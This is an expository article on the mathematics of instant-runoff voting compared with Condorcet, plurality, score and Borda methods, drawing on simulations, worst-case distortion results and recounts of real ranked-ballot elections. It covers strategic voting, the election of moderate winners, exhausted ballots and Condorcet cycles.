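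### When IRV elects the weakest candidate

Ties aside, IRV never elects the Condorcet loser or the candidate with the fewest first choices. McCune and Wilson asked how often it elects the worst of three candidates by other standards, including social utility. For each spatial model, they ran 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters each. Every voter ranked all the candidates in half of the tests, and in the other half each voter had a 35 per cent chance of casting a bullet vote, about the typical rate in competitive American three-candidate elections. The table gives the percentage of elections in which IRV chose the candidate with the lowest social utility.

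| Electorate | Complete rankings | 35% bullet votes |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, one cluster | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| One issue, two equal camps | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| One issue, camps of 60% and 40% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Two issues, one cluster | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Two issues, equal camps on each | 2.7% | 21.2% |
| Two issues, 60–40 camps on each | 3.6% | 3.9% |

When voters rank every candidate, the failures usually begin with a center squeeze that leaves two almost equally strong candidates on opposite sides. The one slightly further from the center may then win narrowly, despite having the lowest social utility.

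The much higher figures for equal camps depend on bullet votes, and an example suggests why. Suppose one candidate has a camp of 50 voters to themselves, while two candidates share the other camp with 25 each. IRV eliminates one of the two. If 35 per cent of that candidate's voters rank nobody else, only about 16 votes pass to the ally, who loses 50 to 41. The lone candidate can therefore win even if they are a little further from the center than both rivals and would lose if everyone ranked all the candidates. If the divided camp has 60 voters and the lone candidate has 40, the surviving ally gets 30 votes plus 65 per cent of the other 30, and wins 49.5 to 40. This fits the simulations, in which bullet votes made little difference when one camp was clearly larger.

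A Condorcet method would not solve this problem, because it cannot use those bullet votes to compare the last two candidates either. McCune and Wilson found that with bullet votes, IRV and Condorcet methods elect the lowest-utility candidate about equally often, and plurality is much more likely to do so. The 21.2 per cent figure therefore supports encouraging voters to rank more candidates, but not choosing plurality over IRV. With complete rankings, Condorcet methods did slightly better than IRV, and the gap was substantial only in highly polarized electorates.

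The answer also depends on what "weakest" means. IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.1 per cent of elections with two issues, equal camps and complete rankings. Adding bullet votes made IRV elect the candidate with the lowest social utility more often, but the candidate with the lowest Borda score in only 0.3 per cent of elections. In impartial culture the chance of electing the latter is 2.8 per cent.

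If "weakest" means having the most last-place rankings, IRV cannot elect the weakest candidate when voters' preferences are single-peaked and complete. No voter ranks the middle candidate last, so the two outer candidates split the last-place rankings. The one with more is last on a majority of ballots and is therefore the Condorcet loser, which IRV cannot elect.

McCune and Wilson limited their simulations to three candidates. In most of their tests, IRV elected the weakest candidate less than 5 per cent of the time, whichever definition of "weakest" they used. They expect this risk to be smaller with more candidates.

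### How often strategy could pay

Green-Armytage and colleagues call an election manipulable if the voters who prefer some candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. The following 100 voters show how the rules can differ:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 20 | B | A | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
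| 8 | C | A | B |
| 7 | C | B | A |

A is the Condorcet winner and wins under plurality with 45 votes to B's 40 and C's 15. But if the 47 voters who prefer B to A all vote for B, B wins even though a majority prefers A to B.

Voters can manipulate score voting here too. If voters give 5 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 0 to their third, A beats B by 281 points to 254. But if the 47 voters who prefer B to A all give B 5 and A 0, B wins by 275 to 241.

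Under IRV, A beats B by 53 to 47 in the last round. The 47 voters who prefer B cannot make B win, because they would have to get A eliminated first. A has 45 first choices, and the other 55 voters cannot give both B and C more than 45. The voters who prefer C to A cannot make C win either. IRV is manipulable mainly when the sincere winner would lose a two-way contest, as in a center squeeze. This is uncommon in the survey data, which explains the figure of 2 per cent.

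The measure counts opportunities for strategic voting, not how often it happens. It assumes that large groups can coordinate and that nobody responds. In this example, the 53 voters who prefer A can make A win again if they all vote for A under plurality, or give A 5 and B 0 under score voting. The German data therefore do not show that strategy would decide 82 per cent, or even 30 per cent, of score elections.

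The results also depend on the model of the electorate. Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the test with American surveys, impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models of one and eight dimensions. The surveys, the eight-dimensional model and impartial anonymous culture gave very similar results, and in all three, IRV and the hybrid that first looks for a Condorcet winner resisted strategy best. In the one-dimensional model, another Condorcet hybrid resisted strategy better than IRV. In impartial culture, most rules were almost always manipulable because every election was so close.

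When voters were sincere, the number of dimensions also affected which ranking methods performed best. In the one-dimensional model, Condorcet methods elected the candidate with the highest social utility more often than any rule that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking, such as plurality or the Borda count. In all the other data, a fixed-points rule came first or tied for first among ranking methods. A single dimension is a poor model of most elections because it implies that only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice.

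Individual voters must decide whether to vote strategically without knowing how others will vote. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, Eggers and Nowacki compared plurality and IRV using voters' preferences from surveys, allowing for uncertainty about the result and for strategic voting by others. They found a weaker incentive to vote strategically under IRV.

Other people's strategy can increase or reduce a voter's own incentive to vote strategically. Under plurality, each supporter who deserts a third-placed candidate gives the rest more reason to leave. In the earlier IRV example, once eight of A's supporters had put C first to stop B, a ninth gained nothing by joining them. But according to *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, IRV creates some opportunities for strategy as well as removing others, and research has pointed in both directions.

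Wolk and colleagues measured the incentive to vote strategically by changing a group's ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who had most to gain, until the winner changed. They divided the gain or loss of the voter who tipped the result by the difference in utility between that voter's favourite candidate and an average one. If the winner never changed, they counted the gain as zero. In elections with six candidates, the average incentive to desert one's favourite was 14 per cent under plurality and 3 per cent under IRV. Under approval voting, the incentive to draw the line between the two front-runners was 10 per cent. Under STAR, the best strategy was exaggerating scores upwards, which had an incentive of 2 per cent.

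This supports the view that IRV reduces but does not remove the pressure to desert a favourite, and suggests that the runoff makes STAR less open to exaggeration. For ordinary score voting, the figure for approval voting is probably a better guide than the figure for STAR, because score voting has no runoff to discourage voters from giving several candidates the same top score, and especially since the best score ballot normally uses only the two ends of the scale.

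### What strategy does to the winner

Green-Armytage and colleagues measured efficiency only for sincere ballots and left the effect of strategy on it to later research. Moving from the hybrid of Condorcet and IRV to score voting with stretched ballots raises efficiency by a third of a percentage point but also raises the share of manipulable elections by about 28 points. They concluded that the hybrid was the most attractive choice where both efficiency and resistance to strategy matter, and that score voting might suit a group of close friends choosing a restaurant.

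Strategic voting can also lead to a better winner. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) describes simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which voters had imperfect information about the candidates' support. Under plurality, strategic voting raised the chance of electing the candidate with the highest social utility from about 35 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Voters who greatly preferred one viable candidate to another were more likely to compromise than voters who hardly cared, so the strategic votes reflected how strong their preferences were. Under approval voting, strategy made very little difference. Lehtinen also found that strategic voting lowered Condorcet efficiency.

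A rule that groups can often manipulate does not necessarily elect bad winners. Ianovski and colleagues report a study of the Borda count, based on Irish ballots, in which manipulators had a high chance of changing the result, but sincere voters never lost more than 5 per cent of their utility. A group can more easily elect a candidate with broad support than one everybody dislikes. In Ianovski and colleagues' own simulations, with small panels and a single strategic voter, plurality was one of the few rules whose results consistently improved with strategic voting, though it still produced the lowest welfare.

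Wolk and colleagues found something similar with larger electorates. Their strategic voters responded to polls that were typically off by five percentage points. Social utility rose under every rule that gave voters an incentive to respond, but IRV and the Condorcet method did better when voters were honest.

The strongest claims for score voting come from its campaigners. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, a page on a campaign site, reports results from two of 720 models, each with millions of simulated elections. It concludes that score voting improves on plurality by about as much as plurality improves on choosing a winner at random, and that score voting is the common method least susceptible to strategic voting. But Green-Armytage and colleagues found score voting among the most manipulable rules. Both findings can be correct, because the campaigners measured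 how good the winner was after voters acted strategically, while Green-Armytage and colleagues measured how often a group could change the winner.

But the campaigners' result depends heavily on how they modelled voters' behaviour under IRV. With strategic voters, IRV and plurality had identical efficiencies in each model, 39.07 per cent in one and 39.21 per cent in the other. One would expect this if every voter ranked one of two front-runners first and the other last, because both rules would then choose between those two. That assumption leaves out the transfer of votes from eliminated candidates, which is the main difference between IRV and plurality.

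Quinn has admitted to a related problem in his own early work. In a forum discussion, *Simplified VSE graph* (2017), he explained that his strategy for IRV suited a lone strategic voter. If everyone used it and several candidates could beat the honest winner, it would elect the least popular of them. He thought ordinary people would never come up with such a strategy.

Simulations by different supporters of scoring methods have also produced conflicting results. Kearns (2017), in *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, asked on the same forum why a Condorcet method had done extremely well in Quinn's simulation but not in an earlier one by Warren Smith. Quinn answered that he had generated a more realistic range of elections. The measures used in the two simulations don't explain the difference, because one is only a rescaled version of the other.

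### Worst cases instead of averages

A voting rule that does well on average can still do terribly in the worst case. Computer scientists have also studied this worst case, which they measure by a rule's distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's social utility to the winner's.

Suppose 99 voters divide equally among three favourites, and all of them rank X second. Each voter gets a benefit of 1 if their favourite wins and 0 otherwise. X beats each favourite by 66 to 33, so X is the Condorcet winner, and X also wins under the Borda count. But electing X gives a total benefit of 0, while electing any of the favourites gives 33, so the ratio of the best possible total to X's total is infinite.

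Plurality's worst case is limited if each voter's benefits add up to 1. With *m* candidates, the winner is the favourite of at least 1/*m* of the voters, and each of them gets a benefit of at least 1/*m*. The winner's average benefit is therefore at least 1/*m*². No candidate's average can exceed 1, so the best candidate is at most *m*² times better than the plurality winner. Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that no rule based on rankings alone, without randomness, can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly as candidates are added. By this worst-case standard, plurality is better than the Borda count or Copeland's method, the opposite of what most simulations find.

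The disastrous outcome with X requires 99 voters to rank X second even though they see no difference between X and two other candidates. Alipour and Goyal instead assume that voters rank two candidates less consistently the closer the candidates are in utility. X would then no longer be second on every ballot and would lose to each of the favourites. Under this assumption, the worst case for the Borda count and Copeland's method has a limit that holds for any number of candidates. Plurality's worst case can still grow as candidates enter, because similar candidates split the vote.

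## Moderate and extreme winners in simulated elections

Campaigners for IRV often promise that it will elect more moderate politicians than plurality does. They argue partly that candidates who need second choices have a reason to court their rivals' supporters, and partly that the counting method itself favours moderates. Researchers can test the second claim by fixing the positions of the voters and candidates and seeing who wins under each method.

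### The median voter

By Black's median voter theorem, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. If voters prefer whoever is closest to them, that favourite is the candidate nearest the median voter, so Condorcet methods always elect the most moderate candidate. "Moderate" here means close to the median voter, so a moderate in Vermont may be well to the left of a moderate in Tennessee.

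With only two candidates, plurality and IRV also elect the one nearer the median voter, which gives both candidates a reason to move towards the middle. With three or more, either method may elect a candidate who isn't the nearest to the median. But IRV's last round has only two candidates, so the one nearer the median wins it. Atkinson and Ganz (2023) point out in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* that a candidate at the median can therefore lose under IRV only by being eliminated before the last round.

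It also follows that with three candidates, IRV never elects anyone further from the median than the plurality winner. The plurality winner has the most first choices, so they always reach the last round, where they can lose only to a candidate nearer the median. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that this also holds for four candidates if voters are spread symmetrically, but not for five. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the candidates stand at 0.01, 0.21, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The central candidate wins under plurality with 29.5 per cent. IRV first eliminates the two candidates at the ends, whose ballots pass to their neighbours at 0.21 and 0.8. The central candidate is now last and is eliminated, and the candidate at 0.21 wins the final round.

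All of this depends on politics having a single dimension. When voters care about two or more separate issues, usually no position could beat every other in a majority vote.

### When IRV shuts out extreme candidates

Tomlinson and colleagues extended their result about the middle two-thirds of the line, which assumes evenly spread voters, to any electorate that is symmetrical around the center. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of voters to the left of point *y*, and choose a point *c* to the left of the center. Suppose that

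*F*((*x* + 1 − *c*)/2) − *F*((*x* + *c*)/2) > 1/3 for every *x* from *c* to 1/2.

Then if any candidate stands between *c* and 1 − *c*, the IRV winner comes from that range. The left-hand side is the vote share of the last candidate left in the range, standing at *x*, when the nearest rivals stand at the edges of the range. As with evenly spread voters, a candidate with more than a third of the vote even in this worst case cannot be eliminated next.

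The width of the range depends on how polarized the voters are. In a simple example, some voters are spread evenly over the two outer quarters of the line, and the rest evenly over the middle half.

| Voters in the two outer quarters | Result under IRV |
|---|---|
| 40% | If anyone stands between 0.21 and 0.79, the winner does too |
| 50% | If anyone stands between 0.17 and 0.83, the winner does too |
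| 60% | If anyone stands between 0.08 and 0.92, the winner does too |
| 80% | If there are candidates below 0.42 and above 0.58, nobody between those points can win |

In the last row, IRV favors extreme candidates over moderates. The threshold is two-thirds of voters in the outer quarters, with a third in each. A voter in an outer quarter is closer to any candidate on their own side than to one at the center, so if each outer quarter has more than a third of the voters, a central candidate with one rival on each side must come last.

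Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the effect of polarization with candidates A, B, C and D at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If voters are spread evenly, A gets 25 per cent of first choices, B 10, C 27.5 and D 37.5. D, the most extreme candidate, wins under plurality. IRV eliminates B and then A, and C, the most moderate, beats D by 62.5 to 37.5. If 80 per cent of voters are in the outer quarters of the scale, A gets 40 per cent of first choices, B 4, C 11 and D 45. D still wins under plurality. IRV now eliminates B and then C, and A beats D by 51 to 49.

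For almost any spread of voters, plurality offers no such guarantee. How much that matters depends on how often extreme candidates win. If voters are spread evenly and three candidates take random positions, the formulas of Tomlinson and colleagues imply that plurality elects someone outside the middle two-thirds about 11 per cent of the time. IRV does so 3.7 per cent of the time, which is the chance that all three candidates stand outside it. As the number of candidates grows, IRV's figure falls towards zero and plurality's rises towards one-third.

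### Electorates built from survey data

The theorem leaves open whether real electorates are polarized enough to cause trouble. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, tried to find out using a sample of over 50,000 people from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. They built an electorate for each state from the respondents' political views and simulated 250,000 elections in each. Every election had four candidates, drawn at random from the voters, and voters ranked all four by distance from their own views.

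In every state, IRV winners were on average further from the median voter than Condorcet winners. The difference was largest in the most polarized states, where reformers most want a moderating influence. Atkinson and colleagues therefore recommend other ways of counting ranked ballots.

When candidates are drawn from the voters, polarization can either hurt or help the central candidate under IRV, as Atkinson and Ganz showed in a simpler model with one candidate fixed at the median. If moderate voters become more extreme, the central candidate loses their votes. If only voters who were already extreme move further out, the central candidate loses no votes, because those voters already preferred a rival. The rivals drawn from among them are also more extreme, so more voters are closest to the central candidate, and IRV elects that candidate more often. Atkinson and Ganz argue that American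 voters have polarized in the first way, leaving fewer in the center. They also find that if one party becomes more extreme than the other, IRV favours the less extreme party.

### What short ballots change

In 2026 McCune and seven co-authors repeated the state-by-state test with less obliging voters. They placed the voters on a line about one unit long, using a different question from the same survey, and ran 100,000 elections for each state and the District of Columbia. Their baseline, like that of Atkinson and colleagues, had full turnout and complete rankings. They then made three changes:

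- Voters in four-candidate races ranked only candidates within 0.26 of their own position, which produced roughly as many bullet votes as real American elections have.
- Voters stayed home unless some candidate was within 0.14 of them.
- Voters misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections where voters form two clusters. "Realistic" means that all three changes apply.

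| Electorate | Condorcet | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, baseline | 0.097 | 0.132 | 0.168 |
| Alaska, realistic | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.175 |
| Michigan, baseline | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.242 |
| Michigan, realistic | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.268 |
| All states, baseline | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.197 |
| All states, realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.203 |

In the baseline, IRV winners are 36 per cent further from the median than Condorcet winners in Alaska and 41 per cent further in Michigan. With realistic voters, the gap falls to 23 per cent in Alaska, a cut of about 35 per cent, and to 8 per cent in Michigan, a cut of about 81 per cent. McCune and colleagues report a cut of about 75 per cent for Michigan, but they calculate it from a baseline gap of 32 per cent, which does not match their own table. Across all states, the gap falls from 41 to 6 per cent.

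The gap closes because Condorcet winners become more extreme, not because IRV winners become more moderate. Percentages also exaggerate the change in Alaska. The difference between the two distances there falls only from 0.035 in the baseline to 0.031 with realistic voters, but the percentage gap falls more because the distances themselves are larger.

Plurality has the most extreme winners in every row, but its disadvantage also shrinks when voters behave realistically. Across all states, IRV winners are 0.055 closer to the median than plurality winners in the baseline, but only 0.020 closer with realistic voters. If realistic behaviour weakens the case for replacing IRV with a Condorcet method, it also weakens the case for replacing plurality with IRV, at least as a way of electing moderates.

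Short ballots account for most of the narrowing of the gap between IRV and Condorcet winners. When McCune and colleagues made only that change, the gap across all states fell to 3 per cent. Abstention alone reduced it to 30 per cent, and uncertainty about candidates' positions barely affected it.

The earlier 100-voter election shows why. C beats B by 65 to 35 only because A's 40 supporters rank C above B. If 31 of those 40 rank only A, their ballots no longer count in the contest between B and C, and B wins it by 35 to 34. B also beats A, so a Condorcet method now elects B instead of C, the moderate. IRV elects B with or without these bullet votes.

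### How far to trust the short-ballot result

The size of the effect depends on who casts the short ballots. McCune and colleagues also ran a version with about as many bullet votes, but cast at random rather than according to distance. The gap across all states was then 18 per cent instead of 3. Cutting off ballots by distance removes the rankings a moderate needs from voters far from the center. The researchers say they know of no thorough study of why people rank so few candidates, so they cannot tell which version is more realistic.

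They also give an example that counts against the distance rule. A voter at −0.5 faces candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. This voter ranks only the candidate at −0.4 under the rule, but someone who strongly dislikes the candidate at 0.4 might well rank the one at 0.2 second to keep the candidate at 0.4 out. They acknowledge that the figure of 0.14 for misjudged positions also has no empirical basis, but this matters little because that change had so little effect.

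Some of their other results do not fit the main finding. With three candidates in Michigan, realistic behaviour slightly widened the gap between IRV and Condorcet winners, from 16 to 19 per cent. The gap was usually smaller from the start in electorates they built with three clusters of voters, one of them in the middle. In Alaska, with three clusters, three candidates and realistic voters, the average distances were 0.086 for IRV and 0.087 for both Condorcet methods and plurality.

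Voting rules with similar averages can still elect different people. With three clusters, four candidates and realistic voters in Michigan, IRV and Condorcet methods chose different winners in about 35 per cent of elections, although the average distances were 0.116 and 0.122. IRV elected more winners who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, and Condorcet methods elected more who were somewhat conservative.

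Both teams also assumed that voters would fill in their ballots the same way under either rule. Voters might rank more candidates if a Condorcet method made those rankings count, but McCune and colleagues doubt it, because voters already cast short ballots under IRV, where ranking more candidates cannot hurt their favourite. It seems at least as likely that voters would rank fewer under a Condorcet method, since a candidate on either wing would have a reason to ask supporters to leave the moderate off their ballots.

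The comparison with plurality is probably the least realistic part of the simulations. Their plurality elections have four randomly drawn candidates and voters who never abandon a trailing favourite, whereas real plurality elections tend to come down to two serious contenders. Atkinson and Ganz therefore suggest comparing a two-candidate plurality election with an IRV election that has the same two candidates and a moderate at the median. The moderate wins if they reach the last round; otherwise the winner is the same as under plurality. The IRV winner is therefore still at least as moderate as the plurality winner, provided that the switch to IRV does not change which other candidates run.

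### Score voting and candidates who move

Neither team simulated score voting. When voters are spread symmetrically along a line, the most moderate candidate has the smallest average distance from them, so score voting would elect that candidate if all voters used the same scale and their scores fell linearly with distance.

But the result depends on how people use the scale. Bullet votes would make score voting equivalent to plurality, while Laslier's theorem about approval voting suggests that strategic, well-informed voters would elect the median voter's favourite. McCune and colleagues came closest to testing this by including two other rules that give credit for lower rankings, the Borda count and Bucklin voting. Bucklin adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until somebody has a majority. With two clusters, four candidates and realistic voters, either Borda or Bucklin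 had the most moderate winners in every state except Vermont, where IRV did. That is mildly encouraging for score voting, but the simulated voters could not choose how many points to give.

Both teams also kept the candidates' positions fixed, although real candidates can adapt to the rule. Suppose that 80 per cent of the voters are in the outer quarters of a line from 0 to 1, with rivals at 0.1 and 0.9. A candidate at 0.5 gets 16 per cent of first choices and is eliminated under IRV. If the same candidate moves to 0.2, they get 28 per cent against 24 for the rival at 0.1. That rival is eliminated instead, and the candidate wins the last round by 52 to 48. The candidate would lose from any position between about 0.23 and 0.77. Atkinson and Ganz also found in their model that the more polarized the voters are, the further from the center a moderate has to move to win under IRV.

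In a later draft, Atkinson and Ganz argue that a Condorcet method would put stronger pressure on candidates to represent the majority than plurality or IRV does. McCune and colleagues caution that if every candidate moved to the same position, voters would have little to choose between, and a third or fourth candidate might see no point in running.

Candidates can also try to increase turnout among their own supporters instead of changing their positions. Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, model candidates who must choose between mobilizing core supporters and appealing to undecided voters. They find that ranked-choice voting makes platforms more polarized than plurality does when voters are not very engaged, when party loyalties are strong, or when one candidate has many more core supporters than another. *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* uses an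 algorithm that lets candidates adjust their positions to win as many votes as they can under each rule, and applies it to ethnically divided societies. In both models, the effect of the voting rule depends on how candidates respond to it, which simulations with fixed candidates leave out.

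## Recounts of real ranked ballots

Many election offices that use IRV publish the ranked ballots after the count. Researchers can recount them under plurality or a Condorcet method to see whether the winner changes. They can also simulate changes to some ballots, such as deleting a losing candidate or moving the winner up, to see whether one of IRV's paradoxes could have occurred. Because the candidates and rankings come from real elections, researchers don't have to invent an electorate.

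The ballots still need cleaning before a recount. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections under variants of the Borda count. They skipped blank ranks and repeated names, and cut a ballot off where a voter had given two candidates the same rank. They also removed write-in candidates, who never had more than 1.6 per cent of first choices.

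Short ballots matter more, because researchers usually treat the candidates a voter left off as tied for last place. The Condorcet winner in a recount is therefore based only on the preferences voters wrote down.

Minneapolis had 35 candidates for mayor in 2013, and the 34 losers can form more than 17 billion groups whose removal might change the winner, too many to check. In such elections, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, tried removing single losers and pairs, then ran the count down to ten candidates and searched again. Nobody knows a complete test for monotonicity failures that works when ballots are short, so their program tries promising changes and can miss some failures, which makes the rates it finds minimums.

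### Eight flawed elections out of 182

Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 single-winner American elections from 2004 to 2022. They left out races in which a candidate had a majority of first choices, because none of the failures they were looking for can occur there.

| Result of the recount | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner | 2 | 1.1% |
| Removing one or more losers would change the winner | 3 | 1.6% |
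| Raising the winner on some ballots would make the winner lose | 3 | 1.6% |
| Lowering a loser on some ballots would make that candidate win | 2 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or staying home | 1 | 0.5% |
| Some voters would have done better by putting a compromise candidate first | 7 | 3.8% |
| The winner did not have a majority of all ballots cast | 95 | 52.5% |

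Apart from the missing majorities, only eight elections had any of these problems. All the spoilers, Condorcet failures and cases in which extra support would have hurt the winner occurred in three of them: Burlington's 2009 mayoral race, a 2021 Minneapolis council race and Alaska's 2022 special election.

The rates are uncertain because there were so few failures. If these elections were a random sample, two Condorcet failures would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 4 per cent. The rates would also be lower if the sample included races with a first-round majority. FairVote counts 487 single-winner IRV races with at least three candidates since 2004, and about 40 per cent of them ended in the first round.

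The compromise failure, the most common of the rarer problems, would usually have been hard to exploit. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Bunney with about 118,700 votes, McCarthy with 92,200 and Goings with 77,400. IRV eliminated Goings, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. If 15,000 of Bunney's supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had put Goings first, IRV would have eliminated McCarthy, and Goings would have beaten Bunney. But if more than about 26,500 had done so, IRV would have eliminated Bunney, and McCarthy would still have won.

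Those voters would have had to foresee that Bunney would narrowly lose the last round, and then switch in the right numbers. McCarthy was also the Condorcet winner, so if they had succeeded, they would have defeated a candidate whom a majority preferred to Goings. A stricter definition of compromise failure requires the tactic to work when everyone who prefers the compromise candidate to the winner uses it. Only three of the seven elections, not including Pierce County's, meet that definition.

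The margin for error was far smaller in San Francisco's 7th district in 2020. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. IRV eliminated Nguyen, and Melgar beat Engardio. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Engardio would have won if 800 supporters had ranked Nguyen first and Engardio second, because IRV would then have eliminated Melgar. On their figures, this strategy works only with 798 to 802 voters. With 797, Nguyen only ties with Melgar, and with 803, Nguyen ties with Engardio in the last round. They reasonably call trying to engineer such a result "an absurd strategy".

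Fox and Bruyns object that these paradoxes can happen without anyone planning them. Candidates gain and lose support throughout a campaign because of debates, endorsements and scandals. Someone might win only because some of their supporters left in the last week, and nobody would know. This is a fair point, but the recounts limit how often it can have happened. If a candidate won because of lost support, restoring that support on the final ballots would make them lose. If a candidate lost because of late gains, removing those gains would make them win. Both failures are in the table, and Graham-Squire and McCune found one or both in only four of the 182 elections.

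### Winners without a majority

In 95 of the 182 elections, exhausted ballots left the last-round winner without a majority of all the ballots cast, although supporters of IRV often say that it requires winners to earn a majority. The published rate of 52.5 per cent seems to have been calculated from 181 elections; 95 out of 182 is 52.2 per cent.

Plurality does worse on this test. No candidate in these elections had a majority of first choices, so if voters had voted for their first choices under plurality, all 182 winners would have lacked a majority.

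Some voters exhaust their ballots because the rules limit how many candidates they can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three. That limit is binding only when at least five candidates run, since with four, a voter who ranks three has in effect put the other one last. Graham-Squire and McCune found that the winner lacked a majority in 57 of the 72 elections with a binding limit (79 per cent) and in 38 of the other 110 (35 per cent). These winners averaged 43.9 per cent of all ballots where the limit was binding and 47.7 per cent elsewhere. The lowest share was 24.3 per cent with a binding limit, in San Francisco's 10th district in 2010, and 42.2 per cent without one.

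The gap between 79 and 35 per cent probably overstates the effect of the limits, because they matter only in crowded races, where more voters would leave both finalists off their ballots even without a limit. In more than 200 races that went beyond the first round, FairVote found that an average of 7.7 per cent of ballots stopped counting because the voter chose not to rank more candidates, 2.1 per cent because of a limit and 0.1 per cent because of a mistake. Removing the limits would therefore help in crowded races but leave most exhausted ballots as they are. Even in Alaska, where IRV elections have at most four candidates, six of the 13 winners in the 2022 data lacked a majority, though none had less than 47.2 per cent.

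FairVote says that winners fall short of a majority of all ballots in roughly a third of American races, rather than half. The two figures are consistent because FairVote also counts races that a candidate won outright in the first round. Graham-Squire and McCune are right that advocates should stop promising a majority. A voter who stops ranking may not care which of the remaining candidates wins, and if enough voters feel that way, no voting method can produce a majority winner.

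In *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson tested whether exhausted ballots had affected who won in 110 elections. They filled in the missing preferences using several models of what the voters might have wanted. According to FairVote's account of the paper, the added preferences were very unlikely to change the winners. This result depends on guesses about preferences that voters chose not to give.

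A limit on how many candidates voters can rank can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. At the extreme, a limit of one turns IRV into plurality. Dickerson, Martin and McCune compared different limits using 1,171 real elections in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. Neither they nor Graham-Squire and McCune offer a mathematical reason for a limit, so the case for one has to be practical, such as a shorter ballot paper.

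### How often IRV overturns a plurality lead

The most direct way to compare IRV with plurality is to count how often the candidate with the most first choices loses under IRV. FairVote counts 31 such races since 2004, which is 6 per cent of the 487 races with at least three candidates and 11 per cent of the 290 that went beyond the first round. In Olson's *RCV Election Data*, a separate archive, the IRV winner differed from the leader on first choices in 20 of 382 files, or 5 per cent.

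In 29 of the 31 races, the winner started in second place. The other two winners, Melgar and Malia Cohen, both in San Francisco, started in third. Although Cohen won the 10th district in 2010 with only 24.3 per cent of all ballots, both she and Melgar were Condorcet winners, according to FairVote. Plurality would have elected someone else in each race, and an ordinary run-off between the top two would have excluded them.

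Under IRV, the first-round leader loses more often in Alaska, where several candidates from one party may reach the general election and split that party's first choices. In every Alaskan case that FairVote lists, the eventual winner came from the party with the most first choices overall. IRV is meant to correct this kind of vote-splitting.

FairVote examined over 400 American races with enough ballot data and found only two, in Burlington and Alaska, in which a Condorcet winner existed and IRV failed to elect them. Plurality would have failed on the same ballots, because the leader on first choices wasn't the Condorcet winner in either race. It would also have failed in at least two races where IRV elected the Condorcet winner.

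This comparison applies both rules to the same ballots. In a real plurality election, some voters would have voted for a stronger candidate instead of their favourite, and some candidates might not have run. The 6 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often switching rules would change a city's winner.

### Condorcet winners in larger collections

In public elections, Condorcet methods would rarely need their fallback rules for cycles. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

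| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association; the other 510 were for public office. The two exceptions were the Minneapolis council race and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Head to head in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

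The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options, compared with about 70,800 voters and five candidates in the American elections. In a group that small, one voter can easily create a tie or a cycle. The polls are a poor guide to public elections, but they show that clubs and committees need a good fallback rule more than cities do.

Cycles can also occur among losing candidates without affecting who wins. McCune and McCune found such cycles in two 2021 New York City primaries, each of which had a Condorcet winner.

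The largest study of this kind comes from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, which Volić directs. In 2024 and 2025 its researchers analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, about 2,000 of them political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. They compared plurality, IRV, several Condorcet methods, the Borda count and other rules. IRV and Condorcet methods performed best, and they agreed so often that the Institute sees little practical difference between them. Plurality performed worst and Condorcet methods resisted spoilers best, according to The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*.

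Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* describes how the researchers tested clones and strategy. To test clones, they added a copy of a leading candidate to each election and varied the chance, from 0 to 50 per cent, that a ballot would rank the copy above the original. The copy takes none of the original's first choices at 0 per cent and about half at 50 per cent. Tideman's analysis of clones implies that IRV should pass this test at every setting if voters rank both candidates.

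To test strategy, the researchers had everyone who preferred a particular loser to the winner use the same tactic, such as moving the loser to first place or the winner to last. If the tactic worked, they checked whether the original winner's supporters could reverse the result by using it too. This improves on Green-Armytage and colleagues' measure, which assumes that nobody responds to the tactic.

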